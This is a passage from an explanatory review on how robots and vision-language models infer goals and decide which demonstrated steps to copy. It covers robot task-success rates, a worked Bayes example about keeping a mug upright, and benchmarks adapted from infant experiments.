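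The robots also often failed to carry out correct plans. The best robot policy, π0.5, completed only 21.5% of simulated tasks when Li and colleagues gave it the correct plan, and 16.3% when it used Gemini's plans. With correct plans, it completed 10.6% of tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions and 47.1% of tasks with familiar ones. A robot's failure to reach a demonstrated goal is therefore poor evidence that it misunderstood the goal, just as an ape's failure to copy a gesture may mean only that it can't make the movement.

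A real robot arm succeeded in seven of 50 attempts (14%) at its tasks using plans from an AI model. That model is named as Gemini in the paper's summary but as GPT-5.4 in the results. The success rate is imprecise whichever model made the plans, because there were so few attempts.

### When the manner is part of the goal

If people understand actions in terms of goals within larger goals, a robot that infers goals should sometimes infer that the manner of an action matters too. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* describes a robot that can make this inference after one to three demonstrations. A vision-language model proposes several short programs that might describe the task, such as putting utensils in a pot upright and in order of size, and the robot uses inverse planning to choose among them.

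For example, a person puts a mug on a coaster and keeps it upright throughout. The task might be only to put it there, or it might include keeping the mug upright. To compare these possibilities, the planner generates many easy ways of moving the mug and estimates what fraction keep it upright. If the fraction is small, the person probably kept the mug upright on purpose.

Suppose the fraction is 2% and the prior probability that the mug must stay upright is 0.05. The demonstration is then 50 times as likely if staying upright is part of the task, and Bayes' rule gives:

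P(upright required) = (0.05 × 50) ÷ (0.05 × 50 + 0.95) ≈ 0.72

A second demonstration of the same kind would raise the probability above 0.99. If 90% of the easy ways kept the mug upright, the probability after one demonstration would be only about 0.06. The robot doesn't need to know that mugs can spill, because the evidence comes from how unusual the movement would otherwise be. An infant who copied a head touch because the adult's hands were free would be making a similar inference.

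*Rational Inverse Reasoning* reports that its method outperformed planning with a vision-language model alone by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 points after three. The robot could only pick up, move and place objects, so the tests included no steps such as tapping a lid.

A robot has reason to treat the way a task is done as part of the goal if the user may care about it, or if the user's method may include a necessary step whose effect nobody can see. In the formula for deciding whether to include a step, the user's preference would raise S, the value of the step itself, and a possible hidden effect would raise the probability that the step is needed.

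A robot that treated every regularity in a person's actions as a requirement would overimitate, because some regularities are only habits. Someone who always carries a mug in a wide arc because of an old shoulder injury does not want a robot to do the same, but the arc would look deliberate to an observer unaware of the injury. Asking the user would settle many such cases, since the person with the injury can easily explain the arc. Asking would not help with a step like grating manioc if the user knows only that this is how it is done.

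Like a person shortening a traditional method, the robot can try leaving out a step if failure would be immediate and harmless. Otherwise, it should keep the step until someone who understands the method says it is unnecessary.

A version of the experiment with opaque and transparent boxes could test whether a robot leaves out demonstrated steps only when it should. The demonstrator would include an odd step that is necessary in some tasks and useless in others, and the robot would be able to see the step's effect only some of the time. A good imitator would drop the step only when it could see that the step did nothing and had no reason to think the user cared about it.

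### Language and vision models on children's tasks

Researchers have given language and vision models many tests from developmental psychology, but they do not seem to have published a version of the head-touch or puzzle-box experiments adapted for these models. The closest tests measure abilities that selective imitation might require.

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) adapts the infant experiments in which a circle jumped over a block. To pass, an AI system should predict an efficient path only for an agent whose earlier detour was necessary. The system predicts behaviour but does not have to choose what to copy.

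In *Vision Language Models See What You Want But Not What You See*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave vision-language models more than 300 tests of two abilities. The models were good at recognising intentions but worse at judging how a scene looks from someone else's position, and larger models were no better at judging this. The intention tests include cartoons like those used with infants, according to the paper's 2024 version. GPT-5.4 showed a similar weakness in Li and colleagues' WatchAct, where it did worse when instructions referred to the person's left or right instead of the camera's. A learner that confuses these viewpoints may copy an action on the wrong side even if it has understood the goal.

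Other results on understanding intentions are less favourable. *How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?* (Wen, Mainali and Sen, 2025) tested four models with open-ended questions about 30 images. The models often misread complex scenes such as bullying or cheating, and smaller models sometimes gave the right intention based on the wrong visual details. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) reports that eight large models could tell with 98% accuracy whether something was an animate agent, but did not use this to predict how it would behave.

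*The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) describes simple grid worlds, based on experiments with children, in which an agent or a language model interacts with a scripted partner. They test skills such as following a pointing gesture, imitating, and swapping roles with the partner. Researchers could add a useless step to the partner's script and vary whether the agent can see that the step does nothing.

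Even if a model copied as selectively as a child, it might not do so for the same reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that similar test scores don't show that children and language models perform similar computations. Children learn about other minds partly through play and shared attention, while language models learn from text full of stories about what people want and believe. That text probably includes many accounts of the head-touch experiment. A model that recommends using a hand when the adult is holding a blanket may be repeating a published result, so a useful test would need an unfamiliar action and a constraint that no well-known study has used.
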